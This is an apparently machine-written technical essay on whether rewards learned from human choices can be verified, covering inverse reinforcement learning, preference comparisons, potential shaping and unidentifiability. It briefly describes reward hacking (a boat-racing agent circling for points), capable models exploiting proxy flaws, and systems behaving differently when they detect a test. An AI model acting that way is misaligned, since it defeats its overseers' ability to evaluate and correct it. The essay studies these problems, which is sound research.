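# Whether learned reward functions can be verified against intended human objectives

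## Reward functions, human choices and what verification means

A reward function gives a number to each situation and action, with higher numbers for what is more wanted. Reinforcement learning uses these numbers to train an artificial agent, which tries actions and shifts towards behaviour that collects higher rewards. In chess, the function can give 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. For many other tasks, nobody knows how to write a reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of a robot's sensor readings.

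A reward function that is only roughly right can lead an agent to behave badly. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, recounts the case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to score points by circling endlessly instead of finishing the race. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare such behaviour to a student who copies a classmate's homework and gets the marks without learning the material. One response is to infer the reward function from what people do or choose instead of writing it by hand. But the inferred function can also be wrong, and usually no correct copy exists to compare it with. The problem of verification is whether anyone can still check that function, or a system built on it, against what people intended.

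### The vocabulary of reward

Researchers usually describe a task, such as driving home from work, as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state, the chosen action and chance. Economists and computer scientists both use this framework to infer preferences from behaviour, as Rawat and Rust (2026) show in their survey of the two fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

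| Term | Formula | On the drive home |
|---|---|---|
| State | s | Where the car is, the time, the traffic |
| Action | a | Turn left, turn right or go straight on |
| Policy | π(s, a): the probability of taking action a in state s | "Always take the ring road" |
| Reward function | r(s, a): a number | Minus the minutes that a stretch of road takes |
| Discounted return | r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1 | The cost of the whole trip, with later delays counting for less |
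| Regret | V(best policy) − V(π), where V is the average return | How much worse the chosen route is than the best one |

Suppose the ring road takes two minutes on each of three stretches, while the road through town takes one minute, one minute and then five at a level crossing. With the discount factor γ at 0.9, the ring road has a return of −2 − 1.8 − 1.62 = −5.42 and the town road has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 4.05 = −5.95. The ring road is best, and a driver who goes through town has a regret of 0.53. With γ at 0.5, the town road is better, with a return of −2.75 against −3.5 for the ring road. The discount factor is therefore part of the objective, and a checker who uses the wrong one may approve the wrong route.

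*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) uses regret to define success. It calls a policy "ε-value aligned" with a person if, from every state, the policy's regret under that person's reward function is at most ε. With γ at 0.9, the town route meets this definition when ε is 1 but not when ε is 0.5.

### Learning a reward from people

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Two of their three algorithms assume that the observer knows the whole policy. The third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories (sequences of states and actions), which is closer to what is available in practice. The records never include the reward itself, as Kang (2026) stresses in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*,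 and many different reward functions fit the same behaviour.

IRL suits tasks that people can do but cannot score. Abbeel and Ng use the example of driving in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A good driver trades off several aims at once but would struggle to write down how much weight each one gets. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to capture how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on it improved the global measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

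Some behaviour is too hard for a person to demonstrate, such as moving a robot with many joints and nothing like a human body. People can still recognise it when they see it. Christiano and colleagues therefore showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network assigned a reward to each moment, and the researchers assumed that the chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B was

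P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))),

where R is the sum of the learned rewards over a clip. This is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, a close relative of the Elo ratings in chess. If the two clips have equal reward, the prediction is 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the reward means adjusting the network until it assigns high probability to the choices people actually made. The team also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps any prediction at 95%, because raters slip even when the right answer is obvious. With about an hour of human feedback a simulated robot learned a backflip.

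Developers of language models adopted the same method. A model writes two answers to one prompt, and a person picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score the picked answer higher, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes this way of learning a reward as common and cites, among others, Ouyang and colleagues and Bai and colleagues, who applied it to language models. For coding agents, developers now use reward models alongside other scorers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) studies executable tests, judges that apply written rubrics, signals from user interactions and evaluation by other agents. It describes tests, rubrics and reward models as "proxies for intent, never the intent itself".

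One formula covers demonstrations and comparisons. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, with

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options c′. This is Boltzmann rationality: better options are exponentially more likely, and β measures how reliably the person picks them. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always takes the best option. Bradley–Terry is the case of two options with β set to 1. In a comparison, the observer knows both options because she supplied them. In a demonstration the options are all the trajectories that the person might have shown, and the observer has to guess at that set. Someone who walks home by the road may dislike the park, or may not know that the gate is open.

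*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) calls this rule the default model of variable choice in reinforcement learning. Its derivations give different explanations of why people deviate from the best option. Jeon and colleagues derive it from a person who settles for nearly the best. Econometricians derive it from a person who always picks the best option, but for private reasons that change each time and that the observer cannot see. In the usual IRL version, the agent earns a bonus for varying its behaviour. Kang proves that the econometric and IRL versions generate identical data once set to the same scale. The formula can therefore fit a set of choices perfectly without showing whether the odd ones were slips or had good reasons behind them.

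### Which objective people intended

Gabriel distinguishes six things a designer might mean by "what people want": instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Three readings of the intended objective matter most for verification.

The *revealed* objective is what a person's choices show they prefer. The *endorsed* objective is what they would want on reflection; *Position* (2024) lists a corresponding alignment goal, what a person would want if rational and informed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) associates ordinary IRL with the revealed objective and methods that try to strip out cognitive biases with the endorsed one. The *declared* objective is what a provider states in its documents, such as the "intended purpose" that matters under the EU AI Act. It is close to Gabriel's categories of instructions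 and expressed intentions, but it is a text that outsiders can read.

A learned objective can fit people's past choices and still differ from what they intend. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes an Amazon hiring tool that developers trained on the résumés of people the company had hired. The tool learned to mark down phrases such as "women's chess club captain". This matched past hiring choices, but few recruiters would endorse it on reflection. Stating that the tool "gives high ratings to strong candidates" would not have exposed the problem, because that leaves open what counts as strong.

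The revealed reading, which takes people's choices as the objective, is the easiest to work with but the hardest to defend as a final standard. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that people click on links that do them no good and do not reflect their values. Gabriel makes the more fundamental objection that no study of what people choose or believe can establish what a system ought to do, because people can be mistaken. Preferences also differ in weight, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticises alignment methods that treat all feedback the same, whether it expresses a deep moral commitment or a passing taste. The endorsed reading, which takes what people would approve of on reflection as the objective, answers these objections. But there is no dataset of these reflective judgments, and people who reflect may still disagree with one another or change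 their minds.

### Where a mismatch can enter

Rudner and Toner describe three levels of specification, using the example of a robot that carries a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug promptly without breaking anything. The design specification is the formula the designer writes, which might include penalties for slowness and for passing too close to other objects. The revealed specification is what the robot then does. It differs from the revealed objective, which concerns people's choices. When the formula is learned from people, the step from the ideal to the design specification splits in two, so a verifier faces three gaps.

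The contractors who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues were given a task description of one or two sentences and averaged three to five seconds per comparison. Haste, misunderstanding or bias can make people's choices differ from what they want. Verifying the step from intention to choice means showing that the choices track the objective or depart from it in a known way. On the revealed reading, there is nothing to show, because the choices define the objective. On the endorsed reading, the verifier needs evidence beyond the choices themselves, such as whether people stand by them after more time and information. On the declared reading, the verifier compares both the raters' instructions and their choices with the provider's text.

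A learned reward is verified in a weak sense if it predicts choices that were not used to fit it. Christiano and colleagues held back about 37% of the data for each of their networks to test this. It is verified in a strong sense if it agrees with the reward that produced the choices, at least about which behaviour is better. The team could test this only in games and simulations with a known reward. For novel behaviours such as a backflip, they had to watch the result and judge. The strong sense matters because training puts an agent in situations unlike the ones people compared. For that reason, Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons during training, and found that this stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

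**From learned reward to behaviour.** A system trained on a reward does not necessarily maximise it, especially in unfamiliar conditions. Here "verified" means that the system's behaviour has low regret, measured by the learned reward, across the situations in which it is actually used. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from reward hacking, which are easy to confuse. In goal misgeneralization, a system acts competently in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal, which is a failure of this third step. In reward hacking, the system scores well on a faulty reward, so the error arose in an earlier step.

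Making a model better at optimising a learned reward, without also correcting the reward, can move its behaviour further from what people intended. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, observe that more capable models can exploit subtler flaws in the proxy for the true objective. A weaker optimiser might never find these flaws. A verifier could instead bypass the learned reward and compare behaviour directly with the intended objective, but it would need that objective in a usable form, which usually means asking people to choose or judge again.

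### Proof, statistical evidence and failed searches for faults

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sets a strict standard for verification, under which a hypothesis about a system's objective is verifiable only if no rival hypothesis would produce the same test data. Brown and colleagues use a weaker standard, under which a system passes if it does well enough by the person's reward function, even if its own reward function is unknown. The weaker standard is enough for deciding whether to use a system in known conditions, but predicting its behaviour in new conditions requires something closer to the strict one.

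A proof gives certainty about a formal statement, under stated assumptions, but it does not show that the statement captures what people intended. Mathematics is a rare exception, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note, because a sound proof checker tests for exactly what is wanted. Brown and colleagues prove that an exact test exists if the robot acts rationally on a reward built from features it shares with the person, and if the tester can query its rewards, values or preferences. They also show that exact verification is impossible when the tester can only ask what the robot would do. Computation sets a further limit. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case, though particular systems and properties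 may still be easy to check.

Statistical evidence comes with an error rate. Brown and colleagues liken their test to a driving exam. They design it to be as short as possible while keeping the probabilities of passing a misaligned agent and of failing an aligned one below chosen limits. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate how much testing a related claim requires. They replace the single objective with a large population of specific requirements, each with its own test cases and pass mark, so that smooth driving on wide roads cannot make up for hitting a rare obstacle. They score violations from 0 to 1. Their simplest procedure needs 3,506 freshly drawn requirements and about 70,000 test cases to estimate, within 0.1 and with 95% confidence, how much worse a system does on the whole population than on the requirements used in training. The guarantee holds however the system works inside,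 but it doesn't cover requirements that nobody thought to include in the population.

Failure to find a fault is weaker than either, though test reports often blur the difference. If a tester draws 300 cases at random from real use and sees no failure, a failure rate above 1% is unlikely, since a system that bad would pass all 300 only about one time in twenty. If the tester picks the cases by hunch, the same result can't be used to estimate the failure rate. Behavioural tests can still expose concrete failures and bound what a system does within the tested conditions, as Santos-Grueiro notes. But two systems with different objectives can pass all the same tests. And if a system behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, even randomly drawn cases no longer show how it behaves in real use.

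## What choices leave open when the chooser is rational

Suppose a verifier knows exactly how a person's planner, the mapping from reward function to behaviour, works, including how far ahead the person plans and how often they make mistakes. Suppose she also knows, from long observation, the probability of every action in every state. A reward function is identifiable if this information determines it uniquely. Usually it does not, and the remaining ambiguity limits what she can conclude from a learned reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly.

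### Rewards that fit a perfect chooser

The simplest planner always takes a best action. Under this planner, a reward function of zero everywhere fits anything the person does, since all actions are equally good. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention this degenerate case and another, which rewards whatever the person does in each state and gives nothing for the alternatives. If that reward is 1 in every state, the person's behaviour is optimal by construction, and the function contains no information beyond what they did.

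To rule out the zero function, the verifier needs an assumption about ties. If an indifferent person would eventually try every equally good option, then someone who never tries one of them is not indifferent. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that perfect data identify the optimal policies with this assumption but not without it. In either case, the data almost never determine how the remaining policies rank, so the verifier could not tell a slightly suboptimal policy from a disastrous one.

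Some of what rational choices leave open about a reward function is only a matter of units. Counting driving time in seconds instead of minutes multiplies every reward by 60 and changes no decision. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward also changes no decision. Potential shaping is more troublesome because it can reverse the apparent motives behind a choice.

### Potential shaping

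Shaping starts from a potential Φ, which attaches an arbitrary number to each state. If the person moves from state s to state s′ by action a, the shaped reward is

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

On each step, the person's reward rises by γ times the potential of the state they reach and falls by the potential of the state they leave. After discounting, the amount added on reaching a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so the return over a whole trajectory changes only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. A policy can't affect where it starts, so this change is the same for every policy. As Cao and colleagues recount, Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping of this kind preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

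An example world has two states, Home and Shop, and a discount factor of 0.9. The reward is −1 for going from Home to Shop, 2 for staying at Shop, and 0 for any other transition. The potential is 0 at Home and 10 at Shop.

| Choice | True reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go from Home to Shop | −1 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 8 |
| Stay at Shop | 2 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 1 |
| Stay at Home | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
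| Return from Shop to Home | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |

The best policy under both rewards is to go to Shop and stay there. Under the true reward, staying at Shop forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so going there from Home is worth −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17. Under the shaped reward, the values are 10 at Shop and 8 + 0.9 × 10 = 17 at Home. Shaping lowers the value at Shop by its potential of 10 and leaves the value at Home unchanged.

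The two columns describe different people, though. One, with the true reward, finds the trip a nuisance and enjoys the shop. The other, with the shaped reward, loves the trip, cares little for the shop and dreads going home. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives a minimal example of the problem, in which an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

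### Why noisy choices do not settle it

People do not always take the best action, and how often they take worse ones is evidence about their rewards. Suppose the person is soft-optimal, meaning they maximise reward plus a bonus for varying their behaviour, with a weight λ on the bonus. With λ at 1, the person in the example leaves Home 82% of the time and stays at Shop 99% of the time. The zero function predicts an even split in both places, so the data exclude it. They also exclude a doubling of every reward, which would raise the 82% to 97%. Excluding the doubling requires knowing λ, because doubling λ as well would leave the predicted behaviour unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) therefore sets λ to 1 by convention. The next section covers the case where the person's reliability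 is unknown.

Shaping survives the noise. Two reward functions of state and action have the same soft-optimal policy, for given dynamics and a given discount factor, if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Kang credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for economic choice models in 2002, and to Cao and colleagues, who proved it for IRL in 2021. It follows from one equation. Under soft optimality,

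λ log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s),

where V(s) is the value of being in state s, with the variety bonus included, and E averages over the next state. Rearranged, the equation becomes

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

Perfect data determine log π and the dynamics but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that for any choice of V, this formula gives exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy and has V as its value function. To show that the actual values match the chosen ones, they consider the state where the actual value exceeds the chosen one by the most. The excess there is at most γ times itself, and because γ is below 1, it cannot be positive. The same argument, applied to the state where the actual value falls furthest below the chosen one, rules out a shortfall. Two different choices of V give rewards that differ by exactly a potential.

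Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward function has n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1), since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. In the example, four rewards and two observed frequencies leave one free number for Home and one for Shop.

The cause is the choice rule, which gives each action in a state a logit, equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and bases the probabilities only on the differences between logits. Van der Laan and colleagues point out that raising all the logits in a state equally therefore does not change the choices made there. For example, making everything at the shop more rewarding would not change what people do there. It would make them more eager to go, but a matching penalty on arrival cancels that. Together, the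 extra reward and the penalty are an example of potential shaping.

If the verifier sets V to zero everywhere, the formula returns the logarithm of the policy. In the example, this reward is −0.2 for going from Home to Shop, −1.7 for staying at Home, −0.01 for staying at Shop and −4.5 for returning Home. Neither state then has any value to the person, yet the reward function reproduces the person's behaviour exactly.

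### Comparisons that the ambiguity leaves intact

The logarithm of the policy can serve as the reward for many purposes. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, provided that the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. Under the true reward, going to the shop and staying there is worth 17 and staying at Home is worth 0, a difference of 17. Under the log-policy reward, the two are worth −0.3 and −17.3, and the difference is again 17. Skalse and Abate conclude that if the person is soft-optimal, any reward that fits perfect data ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, as long as nothing in the environment changes.

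Regret is the difference between two values from the same starting state, so shaping cancels out. Brown and colleagues' test passes a policy if its regret is at most ε from every state. The test therefore gives the same verdict under every compatible reward, and the verifier does not need to find out which one is true.

Some changes are harmless too. Van der Laan and colleagues consider an intervention that removes options, such as a platform withdrawing a product or a clinic restricting its list of treatments. All compatible rewards lead to the same prediction of what the person will then do and how much better or worse off they will be than before, because the remaining options have the same consequences as they did before the change. If a curfew removed "go" from the options at Home, both columns of the table would imply that the person stays in.

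### When the shop closes

Now suppose there is no curfew but the shop has closed. The person can still set out, but they end up back at Home, and the trip still contributes −1 to the true reward. A reward stored by state and action still assigns 8 to going out from Home. An agent that optimises this stored reward sets out repeatedly, for a predicted total of 8/(1 − 0.9) = 80. Its true reward is −1 each time, a discounted total of −10, whereas staying in would have given 0. The stored reward therefore produces a regret of 10, even though it fitted the old behaviour perfectly.

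The 8 is wrong because it is −1 plus 9, the discounted potential of arriving at Shop, and the table still counts that potential when the person no longer arrives there. If the table also stores rewards by next state, "go" has one entry for arriving at Shop and another for arriving at Home. For the failed trip, the shaping formula then gives the correct reward, −1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −1. The potential now depends on where the person actually ends up, so the shaping terms still cancel along every trajectory, whatever the new dynamics.

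Storing the next state helps only if someone knows the right reward for the failed trip. While the shop was open, nobody who set out ended up back at Home, so a learned reward could give that transition −100 or 100 and fit the data equally well. Skalse and Abate show that this ambiguity exists alongside shaping whenever rewards depend on the next state, because behaviour determines only the average reward over next states, weighted by their probabilities under the old dynamics.

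Even a small change in the environment can make a learned reward misleading. Suppose 1% of trips used to fail. A learned reward could contain a spurious bonus of 1,000 for a failed trip and a penalty of 10.1 for a successful one, because the two average out to about zero. If the failure rate rises to 2%, they add about 10 to the average trip, enough to make pointless trips attractive. Skalse and Abate prove the general result for the standard models of choice. If the dynamics change at all, even in a single state, the compatible set contains rewards that are as far apart in the new environment as their distance measure allows. This is a worst case, and a particular learning method may return something more sensible, but the behavioural data cannot guarantee that it will.

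They prove the same for the discount factor. Suppose the shop is open but the system using the learned reward discounts at 0.3 instead of 0.9. Under the true reward, the trip is no longer worthwhile, because its value is −1 + 0.3 × 2/0.7 = −0.14. Under the shaped reward, its value is 8 + 0.3 × 1/0.7 = 8.43. Storing the next state would not help here, because the 8 was calculated with the old discount factor. Both results concern a learned reward used under new conditions. Errors about the conditions in which the person originally chose are a separate problem, discussed later.

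Economists met this difficulty before computer scientists did. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that people's decision rules shift when policy changes, so patterns estimated under the old policy are a poor guide to behavior under the new one. Predicting how people will respond requires the specific reward they face, not just any reward that fits the data. Verifiers therefore need to check whether the environment where the reward will be used differs from the one where the data arose. For example, a reward learned from commuters may rank routes correctly on existing roads but fail when a bridge closes.

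### Experiments that narrow the set

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of ambiguity. Representational unidentifiability comes from rewards that lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment, such as a reward and the same reward multiplied by two, for a perfect optimiser. No experiment can distinguish such rewards, and the difference between them affects no decision. Experimental unidentifiability comes from rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the environments observed so far but would lead to different behaviour in another. This second kind is the dangerous one, but new observations can reduce it.

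After the shop closes, both options at Home lead to the same place, so the future cancels and only the immediate rewards affect the choice. A verifier would see a soft-optimal person with the true reward set out 27% of the time, whereas the entry of 8 would predict 99.97%. The observed 27% shows that the immediate reward for "go" is 1 lower than the reward for staying in. Among the rewards that fitted the old behaviour, this holds only for those whose potential is equal at Home and Shop. An equal potential everywhere only adds a constant, so observing one extra environment recovers the true reward up to a constant.

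Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general when the environments are different enough, and also when the same person acts on the same reward under two different discount factors. The new environment has to change what an action leads to, so a second shop town with the same roads would add nothing. The method also assumes that the reward stays the same. Someone who makes the trip only for the shop, and would never set out if it were closed, might not have a reward of −1 for "go" in both worlds.

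A chooser's reward can depend on what other people do. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds, with rangers and poachers as their main application. A soft-optimal follower responds to each option's average reward over the leader's possible actions. Suppose rangers patrol the north of a park half the time, and poaching in the south always pays 0. One poacher gets 4 in the north when it is unpatrolled and −2 when it is patrolled, which averages 1. Another gets 1 in the north either way. The two poachers behave identically while the patrols stay the same. If the rangers move to the north permanently, the first poacher mostly goes south, while the second behaves as before.

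Watching for longer does not help the rangers. Bergerault and colleagues construct games in which no method that observes responses to one fixed leader policy can reliably bring the leader's loss below a certain level, however many observations it has. They propose varying the leader's policy instead, choosing policies that will produce informative responses. The guaranteed bound on the leader's loss then shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of interactions, so halving the bound takes about four times as many. This guarantee assumes that the rewards are weighted sums of known features. These results imply that records of ordinary use may be the wrong data for a verifier, and that she may need permission to intervene.

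### Assumptions that pick one reward

When experiments are impractical, researchers add assumptions. Econometricians usually fix the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. Kang's example is Rust's model of bus maintenance, where the anchor is replacing the engine and the model specifies the replacement cost. Ratios of choice probabilities first give the difference in value between each action and the anchor. The anchor's known reward then gives the value of every state. Finally, subtracting the discounted value of what follows from each action's value leaves that action's reward.

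If the analyst in the Home-Shop world sets "stay at Home" and "return Home" to 0, both anchors are correct, and the method recovers −1 for the trip and 2 for the shop. If she instead sets staying put to 0 in both places, the method returns 17 for going and −20 for returning, and the fit is still perfect. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, not a restriction, because it does not limit which behaviour the model can represent. That is right while the environment stays the same, but once the shop closes, an agent using the second set of rewards expects 17 from every wasted trip. Van der Laan and colleagues allow a more general anchor, the average reward in each state under a reference policy, and note that this average could come from separate data in which rewards were measured. A verifier with such data could base the anchor on evidence instead of convention.

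A different assumption is that the reward depends only on the state, which data can sometimes refute. At both Home and Shop, the person chooses between ending up at Shop and ending up at Home, so a state-only reward would make their preference for Shop equally strong in both places. The logits in this example differ by 1.5 at Home and by 4.5 at Shop, so the assumption is false here. Where the assumption holds, the reward is identifiable up to a constant only if the dynamics meet a further condition. Kang finds that adversarial IRL, a popular method built on this assumption, also needs deterministic transitions, a sufficiently connected and well-covered set of states, and training that reaches its exact optimum.

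Shehab and colleagues look for the simplest reward in the compatible set. Their rewards change over time, which adds ambiguity because a new potential can enter at every step. One version of their method finds the reward with the fewest changes. They tested it on simulated agents in a five-by-five grid, over 50 time steps in which the reward changed five times. It found all five changes when given the exact policy, but any realistic record of one person's behaviour would be far less complete. With 200,000 recorded trajectories it found about one change, and it needed 8 million to find all five.

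More data also reduce some errors more than others. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that for rewards built as weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the weights falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Their measure counts error in each direction by how strongly behaviour responds when the weights change in that direction. It therefore leaves out error in directions that behaviour does not reveal, and that error need not shrink at all.

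A second version of Shehab and colleagues' method assumes that a few unknown features explain the reward at every moment. To test it in changed environments, the researchers learned a reward in an open grid, then used it in a grid with barriers and in another where some squares tended to trap the agent. In both, the resulting policy predicted the true agent's behaviour almost as well as the true policy did, and better than two earlier methods. The assumption was correct in these tests because the researchers had built the true reward from two features. Somebody checking a reward learned from real people would have to justify the assumption on grounds other than those people's choices, because a more complicated reward could fit the choices just as well.

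## Whether preferences can be told apart from irrationality

Suppose someone picks cake over salad 80% of the time, so the odds are 4 to 1. Under Boltzmann choice, the logarithm of the odds equals β × (u(cake) − u(salad)), where u is what each dish is worth to the person and β is how reliably they choose the dish they value more. The product is therefore ln 4, about 1.39, but the choices do not determine β and the difference in worth separately.

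| Assumed reliability β | Implied gap u(cake) − u(salad) | What the person prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | Cake |
| 2 | 0.69 | Cake, by half as much |
| −1 | −1.39 | Salad |

A negative β describes a person who systematically errs and is more likely to choose the worse of two options. This is hard to believe as an account of someone's whole life, but a person who keeps eating cake and wishes they didn't might accept it as an account of that one choice.

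More observations do not separate β from the utility gap. The standard error of the 80% estimate falls from four percentage points after 100 meals to 0.4 points after 10,000, but this only gives a more precise estimate of their product. A longer menu doesn't help either. If the restaurant adds fruit, the new choices reveal β times the gap between fruit and cake, so the observer still knows the utilities only up to a common multiplier, which may be negative. A positive multiplier only changes the units, like the weight λ in the previous section (β is the inverse of λ). The sign matters much more because it determines whether a system that serves this person should bring cake or salad.

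Now suppose the share of cake falls from 80% to 40% over a year, which changes the log-odds from 1.39 to −0.41. If the person's tastes stayed the same, β must have changed sign, and either the early choices or the late ones were mostly mistakes. An observer who assumes that the person was learning will trust the late choices. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) model such a learner either as "no-regret", meaning that average regret shrinks towards zero over time, or as someone whose behaviour converges to an optimal Boltzmann policy. In each case they prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward or show that no guarantee is possible. The guarantees assume that the learner improves, which would be false of someone whose willpower is wearing down.

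Skalse and Abate point out that every IRL algorithm has to make an assumption like this about how behaviour relates to reward. Most assume that the person is optimal, Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal. All three assumptions rule out a negative β.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask what an observer can infer about a person's preferences without assuming anything about the person's rationality. In their model, a person has a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy, π = p(R). The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. In the cake example, the planner is the Boltzmann rule with its value of β.

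The observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy π, which is what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would teach her nothing. Her task is to decompose the policy into the planner p and the reward R that produced it. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner that returns the policy whatever reward it receives. Suppose a person eats salad on weekdays and cake at weekends, and an observer considers three candidate rewards, one for health, one for taste and one for a mixture. With two situations and two dishes, there are four possible policies. A planner assigns one of these to each candidate reward, so there are 4³ = 64 planners. Under each candidate, 16 of the 64 produce the observed behaviour. If the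 observer starts out thinking all planners equally likely, the behaviour is equally probable under all three rewards, so seeing it doesn't change how likely she thinks each one is.

Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a case of David Hume's principle that a description of what is cannot establish what ought to be without an extra premise. It also differs from the ambiguities that Amin and Singh classified. In the Home-Shop world, closing the shop revealed the true reward because the verifier knew the planner. Without that knowledge, the experiment is less informative, because a person whose rewards were all negated, and who favoured bad options as strongly as the original person favours good ones, would also set out 27% of the time when the shop was closed. The two would also behave identically in every other environment.

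How badly could a system do if it had to act for the person in this state of ignorance? Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues, who studied agents with corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy π the system follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R),

where Reg is regret. In words, the observer cannot exclude a reward under which the system's regret is at least half the worst possible.

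If an observer cannot rule out any reward function, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum possible. Let R be the reward with the greatest difference D between its best and worst policies. Any policy's value under R lies between those two. If it is in the lower half of that range, its regret under R is at least D/2. If it is in the upper half, its regret is at least D/2 under −R, which reverses the ranking. For a single meal with rewards between −1 and 1, D is 2. A system that always serves cake could have a regret of 2, because the person might value salad at 1 and cake at −1. Tossing a coin to choose between them limits the possible regret to 1, and no other rule does better. This bound describes the worst case among the rewards the observer cannot rule out, so it does not imply that such a regret is likely.

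*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites this work and that of Cao and colleagues when it lists difficulties with learning from demonstrations that interactive feedback might avoid. But the theorem applies to comparisons too, since a rater who picks one of two answers also turns a reward into a choice. If raters choose the more confident-sounding answer 80% of the time, a reward model fitted with β set to 1 records a preference for confidence. The raters would make the same choices if they wanted accuracy and mistook confidence for it.

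### Why the simplest explanation can be the wrong one

Mathematicians call results of this kind No Free Lunch theorems, and the usual response is to favour simple explanations. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, yet scientists do well by choosing a smooth one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether Occam's razor would identify the true planner and reward. They measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

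They identify three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy, and a fourth that reverses the true reward.

| Pair | Planner | Reward | What a system maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Returns the observed policy, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what the person does, 0 for anything else | Copy the person, mistakes included |
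| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what the person does, 0 for anything else | Avoid whatever the person does |
| Sign-flipped | Negates the reward, then applies the true planner | The true reward times −1 | Work against the person |

The indifferent and greedy pairs imply that the person never makes a mistake, while the anti-greedy pair implies that they make one at every step. None of the three therefore distinguishes the person's mistaken actions from their correct ones.

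The degenerate pairs are simple because they need little more code than the simplest compatible pair. Running that pair's planner on its reward produces the policy, so the shortest program for the policy is at most slightly longer than the pair itself. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, those lines define a reward of 1 for actions that match the policy and 0 for all others, and a planner that searches for the action with the highest reward. If the simplest pair took a million bits and the extra lines took 100, no degenerate pair would need more than 1,000,100 bits, however complicated the person was. The sign-flipped pair needs only two more minus signs than the true one.

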